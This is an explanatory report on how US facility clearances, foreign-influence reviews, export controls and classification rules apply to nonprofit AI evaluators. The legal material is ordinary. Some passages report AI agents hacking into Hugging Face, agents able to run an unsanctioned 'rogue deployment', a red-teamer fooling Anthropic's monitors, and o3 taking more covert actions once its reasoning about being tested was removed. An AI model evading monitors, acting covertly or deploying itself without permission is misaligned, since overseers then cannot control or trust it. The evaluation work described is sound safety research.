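# Facility clearances and foreign-influence rules for nonprofit AI evaluation organizations

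## What a facility clearance is and why AI evaluators face the question

A facility clearance is the United States government's decision that an organization may have access to classified information. Despite the name, it covers an organization, not a building, and the governing regulation calls it an "entity eligibility determination". Defense contractors are the familiar holders, and nonprofits that test advanced AI models are a newer and more unusual case. Some of the testing that these nonprofits or the government want now involves classified material, and a group without a clearance cannot simply send its staff to do it. To get a clearance, a group must also satisfy the government that no foreign interest has control or influence over it that could endanger the material.

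### What evaluators do and what they ask to see

AI companies test their own models before release. Third-party evaluators are outside organizations that test a company's models or review its safety practices. The British defence think tank RUSI (2026) defines third-party evaluation broadly to include a model's capabilities, safety properties and security. One of the best-known evaluators is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

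Evaluators can do some of this work without anyone's permission. Anyone can download the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of both with no company involvement. For an unreleased model, the developer decides what an outsider sees. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to the model itself into three grades. Black-box access lets an evaluator send queries and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities behind the model's choice of words. White-box access gives full access to the system, including the ability to train it further.

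Evaluators seek access of these kinds:

- Models with safeguards removed. A released model refuses many dangerous requests, and the refusals can hide what it is able to do. For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, METR (2026) received a "railfree" version alongside the final one.
- Reasoning traces, the text that a model generates on the way to an answer (also called its chain of thought). They help an evaluator tell a refusal from a real inability, and they can contain signs that the model recognized a test.
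- Weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, and the activity inside the model as it runs. Whoever copies the weights has the model, so developers guard them closely. An evaluator can do some white-box work through a controlled interface without ever holding them.
- Training records, which cover the data and methods behind a model. METR found it reassuring, for instance, that OpenAI did not train GPT-5.6 Sol against its own reasoning traces, since such training could teach a model to conceal its intentions.
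- Internal documents, such as the company's own test results, descriptions of its safeguards and reports of incidents.
- Interviews with staff, or time spent working beside them. An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access close to an employee's. METR's *Updates* record a step in this direction: in early 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

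Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that wider access carries risks. An evaluator could leak a design, misuse a model that never refuses requests, or carry know-how from one developer to a rival. To reduce these risks, they propose measures from other industries, namely nondisclosure agreements, accounts that expire, on-site reading rooms, escorts, and personnel screening, but they do not propose a government clearance.

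### Company secrets and classified information

A company's secrets, however dangerous, are not classified information. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), information is classified only when the government has determined, under a presidential order or the Atomic Energy Act, that national security requires protecting it, and has designated it as classified. Only officials with written authority can make the initial decision, so an AI company cannot classify its own model weights.

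There are three levels of classification, based on the harm that disclosure could reasonably cause to national security: "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. Companies also write "confidential" on many kinds of papers that have nothing to do with classification.

METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a private system of secrecy. METR sorts information into six levels, from public to internally siloed. An unreleased model gets an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers on that evaluation can see what the model writes. METR wrote these rules itself, but its duties to a developer come from a contract. For example, it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication. METR changed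 none of its conclusions after the review, but acknowledged that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. METR can publish freely once the underlying information becomes public.

The government decides who is eligible to see classified information. Each reader signs a nondisclosure agreement with the government, and the information stays classified until a classification authority releases it. If an evaluator paraphrases classified material in a report, the new text takes on the markings of its source. These rules would limit what a group like METR, whose stated mission is to "discover and publish" evidence, could publish.

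Controlled unclassified information, which falls between the two kinds of secret, is government information that law or policy protects without classifying. The facility clearance system does not cover compliance with the rules for protecting this information. Information that a company generates for itself and keeps on its own systems is not in this category.

The question of clearance comes up when the government provides classified material for an evaluation or when the AI system under test serves a classified purpose. Most of the access listed above does not raise it. Evaluators have shown interest in classified work. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025), from Apollo Research, another third-party evaluator, addresses the testing of models for defense and intelligence agencies. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' association, has named classified areas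 among those where outside assessment may be particularly helpful.

### Clearing a person and clearing an organization

A personnel clearance is the government's decision that an individual is eligible for access to classified information up to a given level. A facility clearance is the same sort of decision about an organization. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, neither an organization nor its employees may access classified information until the organization has a facility clearance.

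Suppose a nonprofit hires two engineers who hold Top Secret clearances from their last jobs at a defense contractor, and an agency then invites the nonprofit to help test a model against Secret material. Both engineers may be fully eligible as individuals. They still cannot see the material as the nonprofit's employees, because the nonprofit has no facility clearance. This is less pedantic than it sounds. The engineers' new managers could direct their work, read their notes or press them for results, and nobody has yet examined who those managers are or who has power over them. (An agency may also grant access directly to individuals whom it designates, but that happens outside the contractor system.)

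Even in an organization with a facility clearance, each employee who will see classified information needs a personnel clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know that particular information. A nonprofit cannot clear extra researchers in case a project turns up, because the regulation forbids requests that would build "a cache of cleared employees". Storing classified documents in the office requires a separate approval.

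An organization cannot apply for its own facility clearance. A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it by stating that the organization needs classified access. The government must also clear the organization's key management personnel, meaning its senior officers and directors, or accept their formal exclusion from access. The holders of some posts cannot be excluded and must be cleared.

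### The program and the agencies that run it

Facility clearances are part of the National Industrial Security Program, which protects classified information held by contractors and other private organizations. Executive Order 12829 established it as a single program across the government. Its main rule is the operating manual, Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The rule counts licenses, agreements and grants as "classified contracts", as well as purchases, so it covers a nonprofit doing classified research on a grant.

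Five agencies hold authority under the program:

| Agency | Its part |
|---|---|
| Department of Defense | Issues and maintains the manual; oversees its own contractors and those of agencies that have agreements with it |
| Department of Energy | Controls access to information classified under the Atomic Energy Act, such as nuclear weapon design |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Controls access to classified information in its own programs |
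| Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Controls access to intelligence sources, methods and activities |
| Department of Homeland Security | Runs a separate program for sharing classified information about critical infrastructure |

This division matters for AI testing because the tests can cover subjects that fall under different agencies. Testing a model on nuclear weapon design could involve the Department of Energy, and a test that draws on intelligence reporting could involve the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Each has its own extra requirements. The Information Security Oversight Office, at the National Archives, oversees the whole program.

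In practice most organizations deal with the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which administers the Defense Department's part. Departments outside the five, such as Commerce, must arrange with the Secretary of Defense for the same services. GAO, the congressional audit office, reported in *Industrial Security* (2026) that DCSA is responsible for an estimated 90 to 95 percent of US classified contracts. With a little over 470 industrial security staff, DCSA carried out more than 4,600 security reviews in fiscal year 2025, yet GAO found that it conducts less than 40 percent of required inspections. That figure covers organizations already in the program, so it is weak evidence of how long new applicants wait. Still, an agency this far behind on inspections probably has limited time for unusual applicants.

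### Foreign ownership, control or influence

An organization can have a sponsor and a clean record and still fail to qualify for a facility clearance because of its foreign ties. The test is for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a US organization is under FOCI when a foreign interest has the power to "direct or decide issues" affecting its management or operations, and that power could lead to unauthorized access to classified information or harm the performance of a classified contract.

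"Foreign interest" includes foreign governments and their agencies, any legal entity organized under the law of another country, and any person who is neither a citizen nor a national of the United States. The term therefore covers both a charitable foundation in Berlin and a researcher who has lived in California for twenty years on a green card.

The regulation concerns power over management or operations, which can come from owning shares, from contracts, from "other means", or from the ability to influence the appointment of even one member of the governing board. It covers power that a foreign government "could prospectively exercise", even if the government has never used it. DCSA's *Entity Vetting, Facility Clearances & FOCI* likewise counts direct or indirect power whether or not anyone exercises it. So a nonprofit gains little by showing that a foreign backer has never interfered,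 because it has to show that the backer could not interfere.

The clause about prospective power refers only to "the foreign government", although the clause before it covers any foreign interest. This inconsistent drafting could suggest that power a private foreign interest holds but has not used matters less. DCSA's wording has no such limit, and an applicant would be unwise to count on one.

Under the last part of the definition, a foreign interest's power counts only if it could expose classified information or damage classified work. The government weighs the facts together, including the sensitivity of the information and any record of espionage against US targets. A finding of FOCI does not necessarily end an application, but the organization stays ineligible until it has measures in place that, to the government's satisfaction, either reduce the foreign influence to a tolerable level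 (mitigation) or remove it (negation).

### Why nonprofits are an unusual case

Much of the regulation's language on FOCI concerns shareholders, voting securities and takeovers. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so the most common form of foreign control does not apply to it. But the Code of Federal Regulations does not exclude nonprofits as a class. Its definition of an entity includes associations and institutions, and a board of trustees counts as a governing board. A separate paragraph covers foreign influence unrelated to ownership, and its remedies concern loans, contracts and income from foreign sources.

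Income is what a nonprofit evaluator is most likely to have to explain in a foreign-influence review. METR is a US charity, incorporated in Delaware according to its *Privacy Notice*, and relies on donations. Most of the supporters that METR names are American, including the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation. METR also names the AI Security Institute, which is part of the British government, and a pooled fund of Effektiv Spenden, a German donation platform. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office.

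None of this shows that METR is under FOCI. A donor who gives money without conditions may have no say in how the recipient runs itself, and METR's list does not give the size of each gift. But a reviewer would want to understand these ties, and every applicant has to complete a form about its foreign interests. METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no compensation for its evaluations, in order to keep its judgments independent. An awkward side effect of such a policy is that the evaluator depends more on donors, including any who live abroad.

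Staffing poses a similar difficulty. AI safety organizations recruit internationally, and a small evaluator may have non-citizens among its senior staff or on its board. A larger contractor could more easily fill those posts with cleared citizens. A grant-funded evaluator may also have no government contract, which is the usual reason for seeking a clearance.

The question became more pressing in 2026 because evaluators were gaining access to AI companies while the government was classifying some of its own testing. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) than evaluators had received in earlier engagements. In May, the Commerce Department announced that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in classified environments,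 according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). By August, the White House had added a classified cybersecurity review, covered in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that evaluations conducted in such secrecy give people worried about AI safety no real assurance.

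## Deciding whether the planned access needs a clearance

An evaluator should work out which rules govern the access it wants before it looks for a sponsor or fills in a form about its donors. Often only an ordinary contract applies, and the evaluator needs no clearance. The answer depends more on who controls the information, what subject it covers and which countries the people who will see it come from than on how deep the access is. For example, a nonprofit needs a clearance to read a single page of test questions that an agency has classified, but not to read the reasoning traces of an unreleased model.

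Most plans involve company-confidential material, classified tests or results, nuclear weapons information, export-controlled technology, or several of these. A test of whether an unreleased model helps with nuclear bomb design could involve all of them if a Canadian researcher is on the team.

### Company-confidential access

A developer sets the terms of access to its own unclassified information. Charnock and colleagues list engagement letters and agreed rules of engagement as legal safeguards, alongside nondisclosure agreements. Developers also care about the evaluator's security. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to receive only the information they need, and to show that they can handle privileged access before they get it.

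METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 is the main public example of how far access of this kind can go. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and saw non-public information, including how the companies use those models themselves. The companies also reported incidents to METR privately, described their monitoring systems and disclosed facts about how their models are built. From those facts, METR concluded that none of the companies' best models could carry out a long chain of step-by-step reasoning without writing it down, which makes reading the reasoning a promising way to catch bad behavior. The access included reasoning traces, according to METR's announcement, reposted in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

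METR and the companies negotiated the terms. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR, describes agreements under which METR tested each company's models, reviewed non-public information and wrote a private report for each company. METR then published a joint report, and the companies could approve which non-public evidence it used.

With this access, METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation. METR says the breadth of its access let it bound the risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed. Some of the evidence rests on the companies' word, such as their statements that they did not deliberately train their models' reasoning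 to look legible. A facility clearance would not have fixed that, because it does not give an evaluator the power to make a company prove its statements.

METR's published descriptions of its security do not mention a facility clearance. They describe background and reference checks, training in which colleagues pose awkward questions to new staff, logins that require a physical key or similar device, and a SOC 2 Type I certification, which is a private auditor's report on the design of an organization's security controls at one date. Even with these measures, attackers stole a METR key for using public models in March 2026 and ran up a substantial bill, and in May others tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by accident. METR (2026) described both incidents as near-misses and increased its spending on security. Under a contract, the evaluator and the developer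 handle such an incident between themselves, whereas a contractor that loses classified information has to report the loss to the government.

The same contractual approach has covered more delicate work. For the risk report, METR's researcher inside Anthropic posed as a misbehaving AI model and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. METR also lists among its assessments an August 2026 investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

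Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need to be able to retrain models and inspect their internal activity, because models increasingly notice when they are being tested. When researchers removed the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model about being in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent. An evaluator limited to questions and answers could not have edited the model's reasoning in this way. Apollo suggests doing such work in protected, isolated environments. A contract can require these security measures, so even this access would not by itself call for a facility clearance. However, giving an evaluator a copy of the weights could raise a question under export law, and a developer may set its own limits on who works inside its offices.

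### Classified tests and results

A contract alone is not enough once the government brings classified material into the test. Some parts of an AI evaluation may be classified while others are not. For example, the model may be an unclassified commercial product while the questions draw on intelligence reporting, or the questions may come from open textbooks while the results show a weakness in a military system. Without a facility clearance, a nonprofit's staff can normally work only on the unclassified parts.

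CAISI's agreements are the main American arrangement for government testing of commercial models. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that five developers have signed them. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated their agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026.

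NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the announcement from CAISI's parent agency, gives the main facts:

- CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of models that remained unreleased.
- Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards.
- The agreements "support testing in classified environments".
- Evaluators from across government may take part, and a group of experts from several agencies, the TRAINS Taskforce, gives regular feedback.

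The figure of 40 covers all the evaluations, and NIST does not say how many were classified. Receiving a model without safeguards does not mean the work is classified either, since METR has received one under a private agreement.

NIST describes participation by government evaluators and does not offer a place to outside nonprofits. METR belongs to an AI safety consortium that NIST set up, but membership does not make it eligible for classified information. To join a classified CAISI test, a nonprofit would need the government to want it to take part. It would also need its own facility clearance, unless it could work under another body's clearance.

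METR can supply software for classified work more easily than it can supply staff. It has released Hawk, its software for running large-scale evaluations, as open source, and reports that at least one government unit uses it. An agency could run such software on a classified network with its own questions. METR would learn nothing classified, but it would also learn little about whether the agency had used the software well.

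### Nuclear weapons information

Nuclear weapons information falls under a separate statute, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Act defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes data the government has declassified or removed from the category.

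Restricted Data is classified from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, without the official decision that other classified information requires. Lawyers call it "born secret." In 1979 the government relied on the Atomic Energy Act to sue *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb by a journalist who had no access to classified documents. A federal judge temporarily blocked publication, but the government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. No appeals court ruled on how far the Act can apply to private work.

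A language model can put together an answer much as that journalist did. If a privately run test elicited a correct design detail that is still secret, the evaluator could have Restricted Data on its own server without any government contract. The evaluator would probably not know it, because judging whether the answer is right requires the knowledge that the law protects. Hiring a cleared physicist to mark the answers does not solve this, because marking an answer correct confirms it. The Energy Department's rules forbid people with access to Restricted Data from confirming the accuracy of classified information, even when it is already circulating in public.

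In April 2024 Anthropic began a partnership with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains the nuclear arsenal, to assess its models for proliferation risk. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that the two, together with the department's national laboratories, had built a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear power or medicine. The agency supplied a list of warning signs at a classification level that the company's technical staff could use, so government specialists did not have to share the weapons data with the company's engineers.

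Anthropic named itself, the agency and the laboratories as the participants. A nonprofit that wanted to do the specialists' work would need eligibility for access to Restricted Data, and the Energy Department has its own process for clearing organizations. Without that eligibility, the nonprofit would do better to leave weapon design out of its test set and agree with the developer in advance on what to do if a model produces something alarming without being asked for it.

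### Technology under export control

Export controls can apply to unclassified information. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them through the Export Administration Regulations and grants permission by licensing particular transfers. An organization with a facility clearance still needs a license for any transfer that requires one.

An evaluator may need an export license without sending anything abroad. Under the regulations, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, which lawyers call a deemed export. If an engineer in California explains a controlled technique to a British colleague there, the conversation counts as an export to Britain. Whether it requires a license depends on the technology and the country.

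The export rules and the facility clearance rules define "foreign" differently. A green card holder is not a foreign person under the general export definition but is a foreign interest in a FOCI review. An evaluator therefore can't rely on a staff check under one set of rules to satisfy the other.

#### The order on Anthropic's models

Deemed exports became urgent for AI companies on June 12, 2026, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, ordering it not to give foreign nationals anywhere access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a license. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report on the letter, also says he threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. It arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government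 directive to suspend access* (2026), and the company shut off both models for every customer to comply. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that a certain activity now needs a license, with no public rule beforehand. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the Anthropic order. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 provides a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a section of the export regulations lets BIS inform a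 person that specific transfers need a license.

The legal basis is open to dispute. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, it is unsettled whether an AI company has exported anything when a foreign national sends a prompt and gets a reply. Members of Congress asked Commerce, in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 Act. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

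The restrictions lasted 18 days. On June 26 Commerce dropped the license requirement for Mythos 5 for organizations named in an annex to a new letter, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The exemption also covered those organizations' foreign employees, according to a passage quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. On June 30 Lutnick ended the requirement for both models, including for deemed exports, in a letter quoted by Cybersecurity News (2026). Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively, according to the German broadcaster DW.

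An evaluator testing either model would have lost access that evening, and a facility clearance would not have restored it, because the order applied regardless of clearance. If Anthropic had kept the models running for Americans only, an evaluator with foreign researchers would have had to take those researchers off the project or wait for a license. Commerce could send a similar letter about another model, so an evaluator has reason to know in advance which of its staff it would affect.

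#### Model weights

As of May 2026, the government had not withdrawn its export control on model weights, although many people believe it has. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models for the first time. The rule listed them under their own entry on the export control list, number 4E091, according to the law firm Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. Its threshold was 10^26 computing operations in training. Even above that threshold, the rule exempted models whose weights are widely available and closed models weaker than the best open ones, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

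In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply it. BIS promised to formalize the rescission by regulation and to issue a replacement later. A year later, GAO's legal decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that Commerce had not taken the steps needed to rescind the rule. The rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations and legally in effect, although Commerce had a blanket policy of not enforcing it.

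That leaves companies to make "risk-based decisions for compliance", in the words of the law firm Pillsbury. Most evaluators can avoid the problem by querying the model through a controlled interface, so that they never hold the weights and have no file to export. A group that wants its own copy, or wants to send one to an office in London, should consult an export lawyer first, because Commerce could resume enforcement or issue the promised replacement.

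### When unclassified work becomes classified

A project that begins under an ordinary agreement can later become partly classified, and the likelihood depends on the government's role. Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classification, covers information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. A nonprofit's work testing a company's model under a private contract is mostly outside the order, with Restricted Data as the large exception. Work under a government grant or contract is much more likely to become classified.

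Suppose an evaluator writes 300 biology questions from published papers for a government agency. If agency scientists then add 20 questions based on secret intelligence about a foreign weapons program, the combined set is classified. Material that contains no secrets can also become classified. The order allows officials to classify a collection of unclassified items if the collection reveals something that the separate items do not and if that new information meets the usual standard for classification. A ranked list of the model's most useful answers might qualify, even if each answer is in a library. A single finding, such as a working attack on software that the military depends on, could also be classified.

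Under the order, contractors and grantees who think they have produced information that needs classification, but who have no authority to classify it, must protect it and send it promptly to the agency with an interest in the subject. The agency then has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. The operating manual for cleared contractors adds that they should mark such material "Classification determination pending" and protect it as though it were already classified.

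An uncleared nonprofit has no approved place to keep the material and no staff eligible to work on it. It should stop the affected work, stop copying or emailing the material, and call the agency without describing the substance over an open line. It should also record who has seen the material and which systems hold it, including cloud backups and the developer's own logs of the test. It should not wipe everything immediately, because the agency may need to trace the copies and will want to direct the clean-up. The agency can then sponsor the nonprofit for a clearance, take over the classified part itself, or split the project so that the rest can continue as unclassified work.

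An evaluator stands to lose most from limits on publication. It may promise its donors a public report and then find that it cannot release the main result. The order forbids officials to classify information to hide a violation of the law or spare an organization embarrassment, but an outsider who cannot see their reasoning will struggle to prove that they did so. It helps to settle some points in the agreement before work starts, especially who decides on classification, how quickly they must decide, and whether the evaluator may say publicly that it has left something out.

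### Access types and governing rules

The table gives the usual answer for each kind of access. If a project involves several kinds, each part must satisfy its own rule.

| Access | Governing rule | Who decides | Facility clearance needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models, reasoning traces and internal documents of a company | Contract, usually with a nondisclosure agreement | The developer | No |
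| Classified test questions, threat information or results | Executive Order 13526 and the operating manual, 32 CFR Part 117 | The agency that controls the information; usually DCSA for the organization's clearance | Yes, for work as a contractor or grantee |
| Restricted Data on nuclear weapons | Atomic Energy Act and Energy Department rules | Usually the Energy Department | Yes, with eligibility that extends to Restricted Data |
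| Controlled technology shown to foreign staff | Export Administration Regulations | BIS | No, but a license may be |
| Copies of advanced closed model weights | Contract and export regulations; Commerce was not enforcing the 2025 control as of May 2026 | The developer and BIS | No |
| Government-linked work that becomes classified midway | Executive Order 13526 | The agency with an interest in the subject | Yes, to continue with the classified part |

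## Finding a sponsor and passing the entity tests

A US nonprofit can get a facility clearance, and some of the government's oldest contractors for classified research are nonprofits. A nonprofit that tests AI models is more likely to fail to get one because it has no sponsor than because it is a nonprofit.

### Nonprofits that do classified work

The Code of Federal Regulations applies its security rules to "industrial, educational, commercial, or other" organizations outside government that receive classified information. DCSA mentions academic institutions as well as companies when it describes who may get a facility clearance.

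RAND, MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses are the best-known precedents. All three are nonprofit corporations that run federally funded research and development centers, which do long-term research for government agencies under contract. RAND's classified work has been public knowledge since the Pentagon Papers, a Top Secret study of the Vietnam War that RAND analyst Daniel Ellsberg copied from a safe there in 1969. The Institute for Defense Analyses advises the Pentagon on weapons and runs a mathematics and computing center for the National Security Agency. MITRE does engineering for defense and intelligence agencies.

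The precedents show that a nonprofit can get a facility clearance, but not that a small evaluator could manage the process. All three organizations have had agencies as regular customers for decades and can afford security departments. A grant-funded group with a few dozen staff has neither advantage.

The Code of Federal Regulations also forbids an organization to use its clearance for advertising or promotion, so an evaluator could not cite its clearance to donors as proof of quality. It may, however, say in a job advertisement that a post requires a personnel clearance.

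### The nine conditions

The Code of Federal Regulations sets nine conditions, which an organization must meet at the start and keep meeting afterwards.

| Condition | How it applies to a US charity |
|---|---|
| It needs classified access for a legitimate US or foreign government requirement, and the access is consistent with US national security | The charity's own research interest does not count |
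| It exists under the law of the United States, a state, the District of Columbia, a US territory or a recognized tribe | A Delaware nonprofit corporation qualifies; a British charity does not |
| It is located in the United States or its territories | An office in London cannot qualify |
| It has a record of integrity and lawful conduct in its business dealings | The rule sets no minimum age, so a young charity can qualify |
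| Its senior management official and two security officials hold personnel clearances, and none of them is barred from government contracts | The executive director and at least one other employee will usually need clearances |
| Any foreign ownership, control or influence is not so great that a clearance would be inconsistent with the national interest | The answer depends on donors, directors and agreements with foreign parties |
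| It has enough authorized and cleared employees to carry out the security rules | This is a standing cost, which weighs more on a small staff |
| It does not pose an unacceptable risk to national security | The government has wide discretion |
| It meets any other requirement that the responsible agency or the law sets | Nuclear weapons and intelligence information bring extra rules |

A typical American evaluator should have little trouble meeting the conditions on legal form, location and conduct. A British group could create an American subsidiary, but DCSA would examine parent and subsidiary separately, and the foreign parent would raise a question of foreign control. Evaluators that wanted to apply together would have to form a legal entity such as a corporation or partnership, because a joint venture that exists only by contract is not eligible.

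The condition on cleared officials takes more work. The senior management official is the person with final authority over the organization, normally the executive director in a charity. The facility security officer runs the security program day to day, and the insider threat program senior official is responsible for spotting employees who might leak or steal information. The two security officials must be US citizens and employees, so a charity cannot appoint an outside consultant to either role. In small organizations, one person often does both jobs.

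Staff turnover can cause trouble later. If the executive director leaves, the board can exclude a successor from classified information while the government investigates that person, provided another employee with the right clearance can take over the security duties. The rule allows no such grace period for the two security posts, which a cleared employee must hold at all times. A charity with only one security officer therefore needs a cleared replacement as soon as that person leaves.

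The rule leaves judgments about foreign influence and national security risk to the responsible agency, so an applicant can meet every factual condition and still not get a clearance.

### Who can sponsor an evaluator

The main obstacle for an evaluator is that it cannot apply for its own clearance. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the sponsor must be a government contracting activity, which is an agency office that awards contracts or grants, or a contractor that already holds a clearance. The sponsor must justify the need for classified access to DCSA, which can approve the request, reject it or ask for more information. DCSA checks for a "bona fide need" (the phrase in its guide for applicants) to see classified information in performing a classified contract, so a general argument that independent testing serves the public would not be enough.

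A sponsor can act at any stage at which the nonprofit must see classified information to take part, including the competition for a contract it has not yet won. At least on paper, the nonprofit can therefore avoid the trap of needing a clearance to win the contract that would justify the clearance.

The work also does not have to be paid. The rule covers cooperative research and development agreements, in which a federal laboratory can provide an outside partner with staff, equipment or information, but not money. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, regularly signs these agreements with outside groups. One could suit an evaluator that wants to join a classified CAISI test without taking federal funds, if the government wants it there and will sponsor it. DCSA could probably handle the application. It serves 35 agencies outside the Defense Department, according to GAO, and the 2006 edition of the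 operating manual listed Commerce among the departments with such an arrangement.

#### When an AI company could be the sponsor

An AI company can sponsor an evaluator only if the company has its own facility clearance and classified work to subcontract. Suppose a cleared company has a contract to adapt its model for an intelligence agency, and the contract requires outside testing against classified scenarios. The company could hire a nonprofit as a subcontractor and sponsor its clearance. The company's own clearance would have to be at least as high as the nonprofit's, even if only the nonprofit's staff saw the classified material.

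The same company could not sponsor the nonprofit just to let it inspect an unreleased commercial model, because that work involves no classified information. An evaluator should ask the company whether it is cleared, since contractors may not promote their clearances.

This route also makes the evaluator less independent. The nonprofit's clearance would depend on the company whose product it tests, and if the company ended the subcontract, the reason for the clearance could disappear. METR refuses payment from AI companies, but that would not remove this dependence. Agency sponsorship is probably better for an evaluator that expects to criticize developers, although the evaluator would then depend on the agency's continued interest.

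### From sponsorship to a decision

The application runs through the National Industrial Security System, DCSA's online system for organizations in the program. The main steps are:

1. The sponsor files a request that explains the classified work and why the nonprofit needs access to do it.
2. DCSA reviews the request. If it accepts, it contacts the nonprofit and starts the clock.
3. The nonprofit uploads its documents between day 10 and day 20, on the schedule that DCSA (2025) gives in a briefing for applicants. The set varies with the organization's structure. A charity can expect to supply its charter, bylaws and a list of officers and directors, and to sign a security agreement with the government.
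4. In the same package, the nonprofit reports its foreign ties on the SF 328, the Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests.
5. A DCSA industrial security representative reviews the package and holds an orientation meeting, according to Cooley GO's *Facility Security Clearance Basics*, a guide from the law firm Cooley.
6. The key management personnel submit their applications for personnel clearances by day 45. They include the three officials named above and anyone else whom DCSA decides it must clear.
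7. DCSA assesses the foreign ties and, where necessary, negotiates measures to reduce foreign influence.
8. When the investigations are complete and DCSA is satisfied on the other conditions, it grants the clearance at a stated level. A Secret clearance covers Secret and Confidential information but not Top Secret.

The deadlines in this list bind the applicant but do not require DCSA to decide by any date. Day 45 is only the day by which the officials should have applied.

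Researchers who will do the testing can undergo their own background investigations at the same time if they need classified access while the nonprofit negotiates the contract or prepares a bid. The organization's clearance does not depend on theirs unless they also hold one of the required posts.

DCSA can, at its sole discretion, grant an interim clearance while the full investigations continue. The interim clearance does not cover some kinds of information, and DCSA will withdraw it if the organization does not complete the process. Interim access could matter a great deal for AI testing because a model may be out of date before an investigation ends, but an evaluator cannot count on getting it.

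Cooley GO notes that some organizations set up a subsidiary only for government work and design it around the security rules. For a charity, this could keep the cleared staff and their obligations separate from the rest of its research, but DCSA may still review the parent. If DCSA decides that the parent also needs a clearance, that clearance must be at the same level as the subsidiary's or higher.

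### Storing classified material

An organization can hold a facility clearance without approval to keep classified material in its office, because storage is a separate question under the Code of Federal Regulations. Cleared facilities that keep no classified material and run no classified computer systems on site are called "non-possessing", and their staff do the classified work at an agency or another contractor's site.

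A non-possessing clearance suits most evaluators. A nonprofit's staff can travel to the agency to advise on test design or interpret results, and leave their notes there. But they cannot run the classified part of a test on their own computers, so they depend on the agency for hardware powerful enough to run the model and for permission to install their software.

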